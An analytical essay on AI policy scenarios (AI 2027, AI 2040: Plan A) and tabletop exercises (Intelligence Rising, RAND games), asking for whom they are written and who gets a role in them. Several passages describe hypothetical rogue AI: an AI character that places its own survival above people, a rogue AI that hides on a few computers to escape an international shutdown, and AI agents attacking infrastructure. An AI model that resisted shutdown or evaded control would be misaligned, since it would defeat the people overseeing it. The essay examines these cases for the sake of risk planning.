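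### Whom the authors wanted to reach

The team's stated aims suggest several kinds of reader. A forecast meant to be accurate is useful to other forecasters and to critics who can check it, and the team offered thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios. The "broad conversation" it hoped to start could include almost anyone. Kokotajlo later said part of the motive was to wake up the world. The team also addressed Anthropic and OpenAI by name. It thought both companies were aiming for something like the slowdown ending, and asked them to set out what they wanted in a scenario of their own, even one of only ten pages.

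AI 2027 anticipates the suspicion that its forecast is really a recommendation. In a footnote quoted by the LessWrong commenter, it says that people sometimes mix prediction with recommendation in the hope of a self-fulfilling prophecy, and that its authors "emphatically are not doing this".

The scenario also had to work as a story. In the podcast episode *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, Scott Alexander said that it had to feel earned, as it would in fiction. He called that the easy part, because the team also wanted to be right, and he noted that forecasts like this one usually end in humiliation.

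AI 2027 seems to be written for informed general readers, with extra material for specialists. It explains how engineers measure computing power and what training does to a language model. The footnotes give the type and priority rating of the defence contract that OpenBrain signs, and the number of officials from each agency who know about Agent-2. Few people outside Washington would miss these details. The longer technical arguments are in boxes that readers can leave closed.

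A scenario can include a president without being written to persuade one. When Douthat asked why a government would ignore crowds of protesters, Kokotajlo said, "Imagine yourself in the position of the president", and described the superintelligences' forecasts, the promised growth and the threat from China. He was speaking to newspaper readers and podcast listeners, almost none of whom will ever be president. Putting them in the president's place was a way to explain why a sensible person might make a disastrous choice. A novelist might do the same without trying to influence a real president.

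### The vice president as reader and character

AI 2027 may have been written mainly for a few powerful people, such as the officials who could sit on an Oversight Committee, but it reached far more people than that. Its website had about a million visitors, and the video versions added to that audience.

In May 2025, within two months of AI 2027's publication, the newsletter writer thezvi listed Vice President Vance among the scenario's readers in *AI #117*. Axios' *First look* (2026) also names him as a reader and reports that the scenario drew attention among AI researchers.

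It is much less clear what Vance took from it. Douthat (2025) interviewed him in Rome for *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*, published six days after Douthat's interview with Kokotajlo. Slow Boring's *Politicians need to take AI progress seriously* quotes Vance's answer to a question about people becoming obsolete. He said that technology "more often facilitates human productivity as opposed to replacing human workers", and gave the example of bank tellers, saying there were more of them than before the cash machine. Slow Boring points out that the number of tellers peaked in 2007 and has since fallen by about half.

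Kokotajlo had told Douthat that he thought such examples no longer applied because people who lost their jobs in the past could move to new ones, but AGI could do the new jobs too. Vance had read *AI 2027*, but he did not address this argument, and his answer on the economic question was one that many people in the tech industry would have given. The interview offers no evidence that the scenario persuaded him. It doesn't show that the scenario made no impression on him either, because Douthat had explicitly set existential risk aside, and *AI 2027* is mostly about losing control of AI rather than about jobs. Slow Boring, though critical, credits Vance with engaging with AI more than Donald Trump or most Democrats.

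Vance's office also has a part in the plot. In the slowdown ending, the vice president is well behind in the polls in March 2028, when AI is the top issue for voters and OpenBrain's net approval is around −20%. He campaigns on the administration's record of stopping OpenBrain from building a dangerous superintelligence. By September he leads by five points, helped by the treaty with China, and in November he wins easily. This story would be very useful to an adviser trying to interest a vice president in slowing down, because it shows the policy helping him win the presidency. The role also has an innocent explanation, since a sitting vice president is an obvious candidate when the president cannot run again, and AI 2027 refers to the office without naming Vance.

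This is the best evidence for the charge that the story flatters officials, but much of the rest is unflattering. Officials look important in the story but not especially wise. The president defers to advisers from the industry he is supposed to control, and he believes OpenBrain when it says its systems are fully obedient. In the race ending, the committee is "jubilant" just as it loses control, and its members die with everyone else.

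The committee looks dangerous in the slowdown ending. Some members of the enlarged leadership fantasise about taking over the world, and some of those who could are sociopaths held back mainly by fear of betrayal. A footnote to *AI 2027* lists the excuses such people would make to themselves. An executive might think he has to act before the president demands the AIs' personal loyalty. The president might think that nobody voted for the chief executive, and that an executive order would restore democratic authority until he worked out something better. Another footnote compares the committee to the "Conditioners" of C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man*, a generation able to shape all later ones as it pleases. *AI 2027* leaves open whether the committee eventually gives up its power to Congress and the public or keeps it for good, and treats both as plausible.

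The officials' failure in the race ending is consistent with the idea that officials were the intended readers, because a warning to officials has to show officials failing. The slowdown ending is harder to explain that way. If the aim had been only to please or persuade the powerful, the committee could have saved the world and then handed back control. Instead, AI 2027 leaves a small group with power over everyone else in the better of its two futures, which suggests that its authors expected power to concentrate and were worried about it themselves.

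## AI 2040: Plan A, in which a president chooses among five plans

The *AI 2027* team said it was not recommending either of that scenario's endings. In July 2026, the same group published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which describes a future it does recommend. Four of its six authors had also worked on *AI 2027*. Scott Alexander wrote some of the text but stayed off the list of authors, partly so that he could discuss the scenario as he liked with less risk to the team's public image, he wrote in *Introducing Plan A* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten.

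### The election and the five plans

In the story, 2027 and 2028 look much like 2026. AI companies get richer, and software engineers keep their jobs but spend more time managing AI agents. The effects on work are large enough to make AI the main topic of the 2028 presidential election, and both candidates try out increasingly dramatic ideas. McGuire also predicts, in *The Coming AI Backlash*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, that AI policy will be the most important issue of that election, although it played no part in the previous one.

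The new president faces a flowchart of five plans, which is the scenario's branch point.

| Plan | What the president does |
|---|---|
| A: coordinated slowdown | Makes a deal with China that both sides can verify, and lets AI advance at a controlled pace |
| B: fight China | Slows American companies down and sabotages Chinese AI to keep it from overtaking them |
| C: burn the lead | Regulates American companies, but only enough to cost them a few months, so that they stay ahead of China |
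| D: do nothing | Lets the companies race through the intelligence explosion and put AIs in charge of research, weapons and factories |
| S: shut it all down | Agrees with China to stop developing more advanced AI |

Short scenarios also cover the plans that *AI 2040: Plan A* rejects. In the podcast *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo told the host, Luisa Rodriguez, that in the stories for Plans B, C and D the United States tries to negotiate with China and fails because it won't let China check whether America is complying. The president who succeeds with Plan A has to accept inspections that the presidents in those stories refuse.

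The deal starts with chips. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so the two governments can order these businesses to sell only to licensed customers. Inspectors trace existing chips through sales records and the electricity that large data centres use. The team estimates that inspectors would find 98.5% of these chips. Each side's chips then go to data centres that the other side can inspect. Data centres that do research have to publish how they train their models, while those that serve customers stay private. AI 2040 calls the publication rule total research transparency.

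If the deal collapsed after several years, America and China would both have far more computing power than before, and a new race would go faster than the old one. Plan A therefore makes new data centres easy for the rival to destroy, an arrangement it calls mutually assured compute destruction. America builds some of its data centres in Mongolia and China builds some in Canada, where an attack is less likely to start a world war.

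AI development stops for about six months in 2029 while technicians install monitoring equipment. It stops again in the mid-2030s, when AIs match the best human experts. Large numbers of these AIs then work on alignment. By 2036–37, 8% of Americans have jobs. The others live on a citizens' dividend, which rises from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for a steep fall in prices. In 2040 governments give aligned AIs control of nuclear weapons but continue to run ordinary policy themselves, and superintelligence follows.

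The authors put the chance that something like Plan A happens at 5–20%. Kokotajlo thinks that even then, the chance of total catastrophe would be roughly 15%. Together these estimates give a 4–17% chance that the world adopts the plan and avoids catastrophe.

The story's timing also assumes slower progress than he expects. He told Rodriguez that there was a 50% chance of AI research being fully automated by the end of 2028, before the winner of that year's election takes office. By his estimate, then, the odds are about even that the intelligence explosion will be under way before the president can choose a plan.

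### Why the team wrote a story

AI Futures Project made its case for a treaty with China in a story, rather than the usual policy paper, because of a test it calls scenario scrutiny. In this test, supporters of a policy try to describe a detailed, plausible future in which it works. The team thinks most AI policy proposals fail this test because their supporters would find that the policy was less likely to succeed than it had seemed, or that it had side effects they had not mentioned.

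If Congress made AI developers strictly liable for any harm their systems cause, the law might keep a few risky products off the market in *AI 2027*. But it is hard to write a convincing scene in which the threat of a lawsuit decides the Oversight Committee's vote on Agent-4, especially since no court would exist to award damages if the model killed everyone.

According to the team, most people don't test their own proposals this way, since they might find embarrassing problems, and testing a rival's proposal takes a lot of work for little rhetorical gain. The test changed *AI 2040*. Replying to a critic in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the team recalls often writing up ideas that seemed good, then finding that they contradicted another part of the plan.

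Alexander also gives a political reason for publishing, citing the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens in a crisis and that the future belongs to whoever has a plausible plan ready. He adds that Kokotajlo meant Plan A as a "floor". When a politician proposes banning data centres or retraining workers, people should ask whether that politician has a vision of where it all leads at least as good as Plan A, and demand better if not. Voters can use the scenario this way as easily as officials.

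### A wise president and believable rivals

Scenario scrutiny can only find mistakes by characters who are free to make them. Alexander writes that America is wise "by narrative fiat" in *AI 2040*, while its rivals "still have to behave in believable ways" and will thwart America when they have reason to. The team therefore worked hardest on why China would agree. Its answer is that China's leaders also worry about the speed of change and about extinction, and that they are losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit them.

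But Kokotajlo stresses that the United States keeps its lead in computing power throughout. The newsletter writer thezvi collected responses to the scenario in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, including one from a critic who thinks China might accept equality but would never sign a deal that locked in American superiority. Another expects America to insist on staying ahead. If both are right, there may be no deal that both countries would accept. thezvi agrees that finding one would be hard, but points out that many agreements looked impossible until circumstances forced them.

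The American side gets less scrutiny. In a comment under AI Futures Project's launch post, one reader observes that the president must already see AI and China as a single problem, although most politicians treat them separately. The same reader asks why the government doesn't simply take over the AI companies. They are unpopular, the Defense Production Act may provide the legal power, and in a campaign about AI the candidate with the simplest solution has an advantage. The president in *AI 2027* used that law to close five companies' AGI projects. *AI 2040* leaves out this option, one of the most tempting bad choices, which makes it easier for its president to look wise.

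Voters elect this president, which gives the public more power than the protesters have in *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo expects large parts of the public to want Plan S, but *AI 2040* does not recommend it and argues that a complete halt would be unstable. The nuclear treaty with Iran lasted barely two years, by Alexander's count, and the START agreements between America and Russia lasted longer but also broke down. A secret project using the missing 1.5% of chips could also become dangerous after somewhat more than a decade. Under Plan A the open projects keep advancing, so they can stay ahead of a secret one, and people get some of the benefits of AI in the meantime. Kokotajlo said he might switch to Plan S if it turned out to be more stable and easier to achieve.

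The story requires a candidate to win an election dominated by AI while much of the public wants to shut AI down, and then to disappoint their voters by choosing a different plan. The electorate plays a larger part in the 2030s, when it adopts the citizens' dividend. Alexander says the team's "excuse" for such political good sense is an imagined network of trustworthy AI forecasters that advise voters, politicians and journalists.

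Other governments matter much less. Alexander calls them "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", who receive data centres and a share of the wealth in return for following the rules. Each country regulates its own companies. When one country dislikes what another is doing, the two argue, bargain and threaten until one gives way. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* sees little reason to expect wise decisions when the strongest bargainer wins, and asks whether the plan is to hold a Cuban missile crisis at regular intervals. AI Futures Project replies that the authors debated how much structure to impose. It considers even the loose arrangement a significant improvement and invites critics to suggest a better system.

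### What changed for readers in Washington

The authors worked out an auction for humanity to divide up the galaxies after superintelligence arrives. According to Astral Codex Ten, they moved this material from the main text to an epilogue and a supplement because they worried that "fancy Washington policymakers" would "get weirded out". This is the clearest evidence that Washington readers affected the text. Alexander also writes that he "was warned against using the term 'UBI'", or universal basic income, for the citizens' dividend, but he doesn't say who warned him or why. The team's "more dignified" members removed another of his phrases, the "Golden Path", from an earlier draft.

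They kept some of the strange material. The commenter in the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* who doubted that politicians would get past such material gave the example of acausal trade, which is cooperation between parties who cannot communicate and have to reason about what the other would do. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that many readers were "really freaked out" by the ending. He partly wished the team had left such material out, but also thought people needed to face what advanced AI could lead to.

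Richard Ngo, whom the team had paid to criticise drafts, objected to describing relations with China as a race because he thought this language made racing look normal and cooperation look naive. According to the paraphrase in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Thomas Larsen replied that people now think and talk this way, especially in Washington, and that a scenario has to acknowledge it.

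Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* independently supports his description of Washington. It quotes Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, who calls it an "open secret" that attaching the word China to a proposal gets it done. But the article also argues that the race narrative may misrepresent China's priorities and seems to be undermining international cooperation. If so, the scenario is using language that helps to prolong the race it was written to end.

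The authors were less willing to adapt their recommendations. Kokotajlo thinks total research transparency is probably the least likely part of the plan, and some of his co-authors thought ordinary audits would probably be enough, but the team kept it in. He told Axios that it is "still good to recommend what would actually be good", even to an audience that probably won't listen. He also thinks people in Washington, though good judges of what is politically possible now, are poor judges of what will be possible once AI has changed the country. The team did rule out proposals that no government would agree to, such as those that amounted to asking governments to obey the team forever.

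These edits all affect the scenario's subject matter, vocabulary or framing, but none shows that the authors made a president the decider because officials would be reading. It would be strong evidence if the team had started with, say, a strike or a court ruling forcing the slowdown and then substituted a president on advice about Washington, but neither Alexander nor Kokotajlo describes such a change. The race framing comes closest, because if the problem is a contest between two states, their leaders are the obvious people to end it. But a plan based on a treaty would need national leaders whoever was reading.

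Kokotajlo now wishes the story had shown the United States regulating its own companies before asking China to do the same, a change that would probably give Congress and American regulators larger roles. He changed his mind after receiving feedback, and said the new order is more plausible and a better strategy. He also said that China would take the talks more seriously and the benefits would start sooner.

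### Krier on elites, Ngo on optimism

Séb Krier, who works on AGI policy at Google DeepMind, objects to the power that Plan A gives to officials. In his summary, "a cadre of elites" decides which research to permit and limits the world's computing power and robots. He thinks societies do better by trial and error, except against a few dangers such as engineered diseases. He also thinks the authors worry too much about companies and too little about the state, which has caused more of history's horrors than companies have. The monitoring system would catch countries that break the deal, but it would do less to stop a government from abusing the system itself.

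The team replied in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* that it does not propose a central planner. Regulators would ban only the most dangerous kinds of research, and anyone could inspect the evidence behind a ban. More companies and countries would take part than do now, and the plan would leave an extra ten years for trial and error before superintelligence. The president already has the power to take control of a company under the Defense Production Act or to block the release of a model with export controls.

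Letting people read the evidence for a ban is a good answer to the charge of secrecy, but a weaker one to the charge of elite control, because those people still have no vote on the ban. A commenter added that a president who uses such powers today loses political capital and may be defeated in court, so a permanent system would make the powers easier to use. One author conceded in the discussion that Plan A involves governments in AI more than the present system does, and that this is a real drawback for anyone who expects governments to handle AI badly.

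Several readers also disliked the reply's tone. It listed many of Krier's statements as "false representations" (16 quotations, by one commenter's count), though some looked more like ordinary disagreements. The two sides may disagree mainly about how powerful AI will become. If AI can never run factories and laboratories without people, Plan A sacrifices a great deal of freedom and growth to prevent something that was not going to happen.

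Krier also objects to the form of scenarios, which he thinks blend description, prediction and recommendation into one story and use detail that creates a false sense of coherence. Psychological research on detailed stories can help to assess the worry about coherence. The team largely accepted the point about blending and wished it had done better. It called the problem inherent to the format and pointed to a supplement that tries to separate predictions from recommendations. Kokotajlo's rule is that everything except the main recommendations is a prediction, but even this leaves unclear cases. For example, foreigners receive a smaller dividend than Americans in the story because the team thinks this is what would happen, although it would prefer equal payments in the long run.

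Ngo makes a similar criticism in his essay "Selective Optimism". He regards *AI 2040* as an optimistic forecast, which leaves out both what the authors think unlikely and what they think undesirable. Readers cannot tell whether an event is included because the authors want it or because they could not get anything better. His main example is the handover of 2040, which comes only a year after people begin to trust the AIs. He thinks most people could not understand the change in that time, let alone consent to it. He also worries that when safety advocates present such rapid progress as the cautious option, anything slower starts to look politically impossible.

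The date in the title supports his complaint, because the needs of the story helped determine it. According to thezvi, the authors would also prefer a slower handover. Alexander says the intelligence explosion follows soon after the handover "just for narrative flow", and that if the AIs need until 2100 to be sure of their work, people should let them take that long. Ngo had advised the team to remove every date after the deal, but thezvi thinks critics would then have mocked the authors for leaving them out.

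Ngo also expects domestic politics to matter more than "AI 2040: Plan A" does. Republicans and Democrats already fear that the other side will use technology against them, and China's leaders fear losing control of their own population. He thinks these fears could make both governments cautious well before superintelligence. A scenario built on his view would need a larger cast, with parties and their supporters affecting the outcome before any summit. thezvi replies that most readers would find a story without distrust between America and China unrealistic. Kokotajlo later came to prefer regulating at home first, which is closer to Ngo's view.

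### From the website to the Senate

Some readers were unsure who the scenario was for. In the *AI 2040 Plan A thread*, one person guessed that politicians' staff would read it and that it would raise the authors' standing as advisers, noting that Senator Bernie Sanders might not have interviewed Kokotajlo without *AI 2027*. Another thought the name was clever, because politicians would soon be looking for a comprehensive plan and this one was already called Plan A. Either way, the scenario could influence officials who never read it.

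Another reader, whom *AI 2040* had convinced that the government needed to prepare, asked in the post *What's the plan for Plan A legislation* whether there was a bill that people could urge their local representatives to support. A flowchart for a president in 2029 is little help to a citizen who wants to lobby a representative.

Kokotajlo has suggested steps the government could take sooner. One would limit how much computing power AI companies use for research, for example by reserving 80% for customers. He also wants the government to track chips, protect whistleblowers, hire AI experts, and either enforce its export controls or repeal them. He told Rodriguez that the limit on research was more feasible than people in Washington would expect, and that some researchers at the companies were interested in it. Many of these steps would need officials and legislators to act well before the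 next presidential election.

The team consulted policymakers and national security experts while writing *AI 2040* and has continued to seek out officials since. On 30 September 2026, less than three months after publication, Kokotajlo testified to the US Senate. His testimony is a clear example of the inside route, although senators' willingness to hear him doesn't show that he persuaded them. It also brought his case to Congress, which has only a small part in *AI 2027*.

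## Tabletop exercises in which officials play the deciders

In a tabletop exercise, officials and experts act out a scenario, each playing a government, a company or a single person. Each turn, a facilitator describes the situation, the players negotiate and announce what they will do, and the facilitator decides what happens, often by rolling dice. At the end, the group discusses how it went.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) places tabletop exercises between decision games and full-scale wargames. In a decision game, which takes an hour or two, players explain how they would respond to a situation, but their answers usually don't affect what happens next. A full-scale wargame can last more than a week and take a year to plan.

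Somebody has to list the roles before the first turn, and those roles make up most of the cast. Anyone left out can enter the story only if a player or the facilitator brings them up.

### A president, a chief of staff and a rogue AI

In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, the AI researcher Steven Adler describes a session of the AI Futures Project's exercise with a dozen people. The organisers gave each player a character with influence over AI. Two players were the US president and his chief of staff, one man played the entire AI safety community, and Adler played the AI. Each half-hour round covered a few months, and AI improved as fast as it does in *AI 2027*.

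Adler first rolled dice to determine the values of his character, an AI. The resulting AI was not evil, but it would put its own survival ahead of doing right by people if forced to choose. Adler admits that a real superintelligence would make better plans than he could, so the game may be too easy for the humans in it.

The human players can lose even if they agree to shut the AI down. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, a post from the newsletter The Real AI, recalls a session in Washington with well-known AI thinkers and senior government officials, some of them retired. After the AI openly went rogue, the players agreed on an international shutdown and unplugged all the servers. This took a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a handful of computers. The players did not act out the AI's victory, but in the discussion afterwards they largely agreed that it would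 probably find a way to win.

A more recent version starts in January 2028 and lasts three to four hours. In its announcement of an *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance lists these roles: the US government, the leadership and the safety team of a leading AI company, China, the press and public, and the AIs. The facilitator, called "Reality", plays the rest of the world.

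The facilitator, as Reality, therefore controls Congress, the courts, unions and smaller countries. A player who wants a judge to halt a data centre has to convince the facilitator that a judge might do it, and may also need a good dice roll. Voters are slightly better represented, since one player speaks for both them and the press. But one player can hardly show newspapers, laid-off workers and contented shareholders disagreeing.

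*AI 2027* was written with about 25 of these exercises to draw on. It was drafted one period at a time until it reached an ending, then scrapped and rewritten the same way. A tabletop exercise has the same structure, because the players respond to a few months of events and the next few months follow from their responses. Writers who have watched several people play the president will have a better idea of what a president might try. It is hard to tell how much any single game contributed to the plot.

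*AI 2027* has since influenced the exercise as well. Adler's session used the scenario's pace of progress, and the Montréal group recommends reading it beforehand. If players who have just read it produce a similar ending, that does little to confirm its forecast.

### Four teams in Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising, the game that Gruetzemacher and colleagues studied, grew out of role-plays that researchers in Oxford and Cambridge began in 2017. Two teams play the United States and China, and two play technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. CSER, the Cambridge centre that helped develop the game, says on its *Intelligence Rising* page that a typical exercise has four to twelve players and lasts about four hours. Each round covers two years, so a game can run into the 2030s.

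In each round, every team chooses two policy actions and describes them in its own words. It also divides its research effort among projects on a "technology tree", a chart of how advances depend on one another. Teams can keep these choices secret from one another. The facilitator tracks each team's budget and its soft, military and cyber power, and uses them to decide whether an action succeeds.

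Gruetzemacher and colleagues cover 43 games, totalling almost 200 hours, played between September 2020 and July 2024. Five were at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to know a lot about AI risk. The rest were for existing groups, including seven university courses, seven think tanks or charities, six student groups, four AI companies and two insurers. About half the games were in Britain. At least 39 of the 43 included someone with expert knowledge of AI. However, the list of groups has no category for government departments, so most of those who played presidents were probably students, researchers or company staff.

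The findings are patterns that three experienced facilitators remembered, with few counts to support them. The facilitators had also designed the game and helped write the study. They had filled in a report form for only 17 of the games, and a fourth author, who had not run any games, used these forms to prepare reminders for them. Each facilitator then answered three questions in writing, and together they grouped the answers on virtual sticky notes. The authors acknowledge that this can introduce bias.

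The companies almost always raced when their research was public. They spent a good deal of time telling governments how important safety was, but often neglected it themselves. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to wait, but no team delayed because of safety concerns. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader. Agreements to slow down or develop the technology jointly were rare, and somebody usually cheated. The games that went well tended to involve cooperation between states or a pause before AGI.

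Some of this follows from the game's rules. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI in the last round, and each then rolled dice to see whether its system was safe. One unsafe system was enough to cause a bad ending. If each system has a 70% chance of being safe, for example, the world survives one deployment 70% of the time, two deployments 49% of the time and three 34% of the time. A close race is therefore dangerous under this rule even if every player is careful. The facilitators also found that governments kept reacting too late, but they had designed the game so that companies would get ahead unless governments acted early.

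Players portrayed the Chinese government as at least as serious about safety as the American one, and more consistent. But the players were mainly Europeans and Americans, and many were visibly less comfortable playing Chinese roles than Western ones, so their performance is better evidence of what Western AI specialists think of the Chinese government than of what it would do.

Congress and the courts have no team, but an American team that tries to nationalise a company may have to pass a dice check for opposition in Congress or for a lawsuit by the company. Unlike the president in *AI 2027*, American teams very rarely used the Defense Production Act. The facilitators think companies avoided its use against them because they had become rich and influential by late in the game.

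Dice also stand in for voters in the US election, which takes place every two rounds, and the facilitator takes account of the economy, foreign interference and unrest over unemployment. Such unrest is the main way workers can affect the result. American teams often used one of their few actions to seek re-election, and a change of party could wreck agreements with other countries. Taiwan has no team either, although in around a third of the most recent games China invaded it to take its chip factories.

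### RAND's committee of advisers

RAND, a large American research organisation, runs shorter games in which the players' roles are much closer to their real jobs. Girven, who works on the programme, counted 52 sessions of nine scenarios in about a year, and the total is now in the hundreds, according to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*. In the American versions, the players usually form the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. The facilitator plays the national security adviser. Ten to sixteen people can play in two hours without preparing.

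*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions of a tabletop exercise, beginning in spring 2025, in which the players act as a committee. In the first turn, unknown attackers have hit vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. In the second turn, set a week later, the committee learns that AI agents acting on their own were responsible, and that they are spreading around the world and taking over factories.

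| Session | Current or former US officials | Analysts from RAND and elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 12 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 |
| 3 | 1 | 11 |
| 4 | 11 | 0 |

Analysts made up two-thirds of the players, so only the fourth session consisted of officials practising something like their own work.

The players' choices in the first turn depended on whom they blamed for the attack, and some responses ruled out others. If China was behind it, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prevent a move on Taiwan. If a rogue AI was behind it, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. They also looked for steps that made sense in either case, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have reached. In the second turn, every group wanted to strike back at the AI but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off one data centre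 to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

Smith and colleagues report that players wanted three things in place before such a crisis: experts who can analyse an AI attack quickly, infrastructure with secure backups, and a detailed response plan. Players in every session also wanted international cooperation, including with China, and thought a back channel to Beijing would help.

A different scenario split the players over China. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six sessions in which China launches a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year. An American company then says it has already reached AGI and asks Washington for support. Players who mainly feared falling behind wanted to speed up American work or hold back China's. Players who worried more about safety would give up some of the American lead for an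 understanding with Beijing. Aschenbrenner's single-minded US government leaves out this disagreement, which arose even among people playing one committee.

RAND writes both turns of a game in advance, so the second turn begins with the same briefing whether the players recommend a blockade or a treaty in the first. The players are not strictly deciders, since their choices don't change the ending and, even within the scenario, they only advise an absent president. By the classification in *Strategic Insights*, this makes the exercise closer to a decision game, although RAND calls it a tabletop exercise.

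The committee has no seat for Congress, a court, a union, a voter or an ally. Players can speak for such groups if the office they play has some responsibility for them. In two of the four Robot Insurgency sessions, the players discussed the public at length, first as people who might panic and later as people who might help. Some wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others thought vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed. They agreed only that the government needed a plan for talking to the public.

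Setting the game in a crisis also keeps the committee small. Smith and colleagues think the US government is unlikely to deal with AGI mainly through laws passed in advance, so their game starts after the damage has begun, when a legislature has little time to act. But some sessions ended with a discussion of what could have prevented the crisis. In two of these, players considered building shutdown switches into large numbers of products and raised concerns about security and civil rights. Congress and the courts would expect a say in these matters, which came up when the players considered the time before the attack.

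### A short list of roles produces a small cast

In a game with six roles, only six parties can shape the future, because nobody else gets a turn. The organisers choose this small cast when they invite the players, but if a writer then bases a scenario on many such games, readers may mistake the cast for a finding.

A role brings a player's attention as well as permission to act, which makes the effect stronger. In a half-hour turn, the person playing the president spends half an hour thinking about what a president could do, while the dockworkers' union gets only the thought a busy facilitator can spare between rulings. If unions, judges and foreign parliaments rarely do anything clever in these games, the reason may only be that nobody was assigned to think for them.

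Games can still surprise the people who run them. In Intelligence Rising, countries that were falling behind launched attacks the facilitators had not assigned, and watching this made the facilitators much more worried about war. Players also often objected to the organisers' assumption that a single company could become rich enough to "capture the future", which is close to what OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*. So a game can provide some evidence about how people in a given position might behave, but very little about whether anyone outside the room has power.

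*AI 2027* has reasons for its small cast apart from the 25 tabletop exercises, especially the speed of events and the secrecy around the strongest models, so the exercises did not necessarily cause it. But they are not additional evidence that a few people will make the decisions.

RAND has a good defence of this casting, because its games rehearse real duties. The Principals Committee exists and would meet after an attack like this one. Similarly, a hospital practising for a train crash includes surgeons and nurses but not the transport ministry, which doesn't imply that medical staff run the railways. Girven describes the aim as "not prediction but preparedness". This defence best fits the session with eleven officials and is weaker for the exercises behind *AI 2027*, because the team used them in a forecast. Intelligence Rising is mainly a teaching game, but it is also used to explore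 plausible futures and advise policymakers.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues reply more directly in a footnote, where they report that they tried adding other teams in the early, unstructured days of the game. Teams that had neither advanced AI research of their own nor direct authority over it had few options and tended to make little difference. This is the nearest thing to a test of the circularity, and it favours the view that power really is concentrated. But the facilitators decided what those teams could achieve, so the result may partly reflect the facilitators' own beliefs. Nor is it a reason to exclude Congress or a court, since both have authority over AI companies. Gruetzemacher and colleagues themselves recommend a larger wargame with many more actors where resources allow.

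RAND has also run exercises with other casts. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) had fifteen to twenty senior officials in each of Germany, the Netherlands and France play cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model that the players' own government had backed and funded. The ministers had to decide whether to act against a national champion while depending on its developer for information about the risks. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model that anyone could download, and the ministers lost their leverage. Players cast as a Washington committee facing a Chinese moonshot would have little reason to discuss these problems.

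Other sessions included roles outside government. Society Speaks' *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Business and Civil Society Scenario* (2026) describes a RAND exercise in which players acted as business and civil society leaders. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) draws on five RAND exercises, interviews and earlier research to identify useful roles for people who rarely appear in the best-known scenarios. Insurers, investors and large customers can demand safety measures before they do business with a developer. Unions and employers can plan for job losses and retraining.

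These findings are open to the same objection, since a player cast as an insurer will look for something insurers can do. They show that insurers have options that a game without them would probably miss, but not that insurers could change the ending. To test that, an organiser would have to run the same crisis several times with the same rules and facilitator, sometimes with the extra roles and sometimes without. The lost game in Washington would be a good candidate, because the players lost through the few months it took to shut the system down. With data-centre owners, a federal judge and several foreign governments in the game, the shutdown might have taken a year, or someone might have forced it sooner. If the ending stayed the same, there would be a better case for leaving these roles out.

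### Whether playing changes minds

Adler says in his title that one session changed how he thinks about AI risk. About a year later, *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* still used the Washington game to argue that one escaped superintelligence might be enough to defeat humanity. Both writers were already deeply interested in the subject, and neither account shows how a sceptical official would react.

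The facilitators of Intelligence Rising saw large changes in players' beliefs. Many players took the possibility of radical change from AI more seriously and became less confident that good intentions would lead to a good outcome. Players tended to discuss privacy, disinformation and bias in early rounds, especially before the release of ChatGPT, and catastrophe in later ones. However, the game's technology tree led them towards more dangerous systems as play went on, so this shift does not show that they left with different views. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe these findings as impressions from talking to players during and just after the games, and were preparing a separate study with surveys and interviews. Imagining an event can also make it seem more likely, so a change of mind after a game is not necessarily an improvement.

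The facilitators changed their views too, becoming more willing to accept China winning an AI race if an agreement protected the independence of Western states. Each had run 15 to 20 games, far more than a typical player sees, but they had also made the rulings that produced the outcomes.

The evidence that games affect policy is even weaker. Smith and colleagues list the capabilities that players wanted, but they did not measure players' opinions before and after the game or track what players did once they returned to their departments. An official who asks for a back channel to Beijing during an exercise may already have wanted one for years, and may do nothing about it afterwards.

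## Scenarios for European officials, the general public and investors

Writing for a different reader may change a scenario, much as bringing in different players changed RAND's European exercise. Since the summer of 2025, authors have described the arrival of advanced AI for European policymakers, the book-buying public and investors.

### Five futures for policymakers in Brussels

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) sets out five futures, each with two endings. Its four authors work at the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) and published the scenarios on 10 July, three months after *AI 2027*. CFG designed them for decision-makers, "especially policymakers". In its press release, *‘Business-as-usual’ AI future is impossible, warns new scenario analysis*, CFG describes the scenarios as challenging assumptions still common among European policymakers. It also sought money for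 workshops in Brussels, private briefings, and versions for people who work on defence, democracy or economic policy.

The team started with 25 uncertainties and kept nine that were as independent of one another as possible. It turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster, or whether one developer is at least a year ahead of the rest. The nine questions have 2⁹, or 512, possible combinations of answers.

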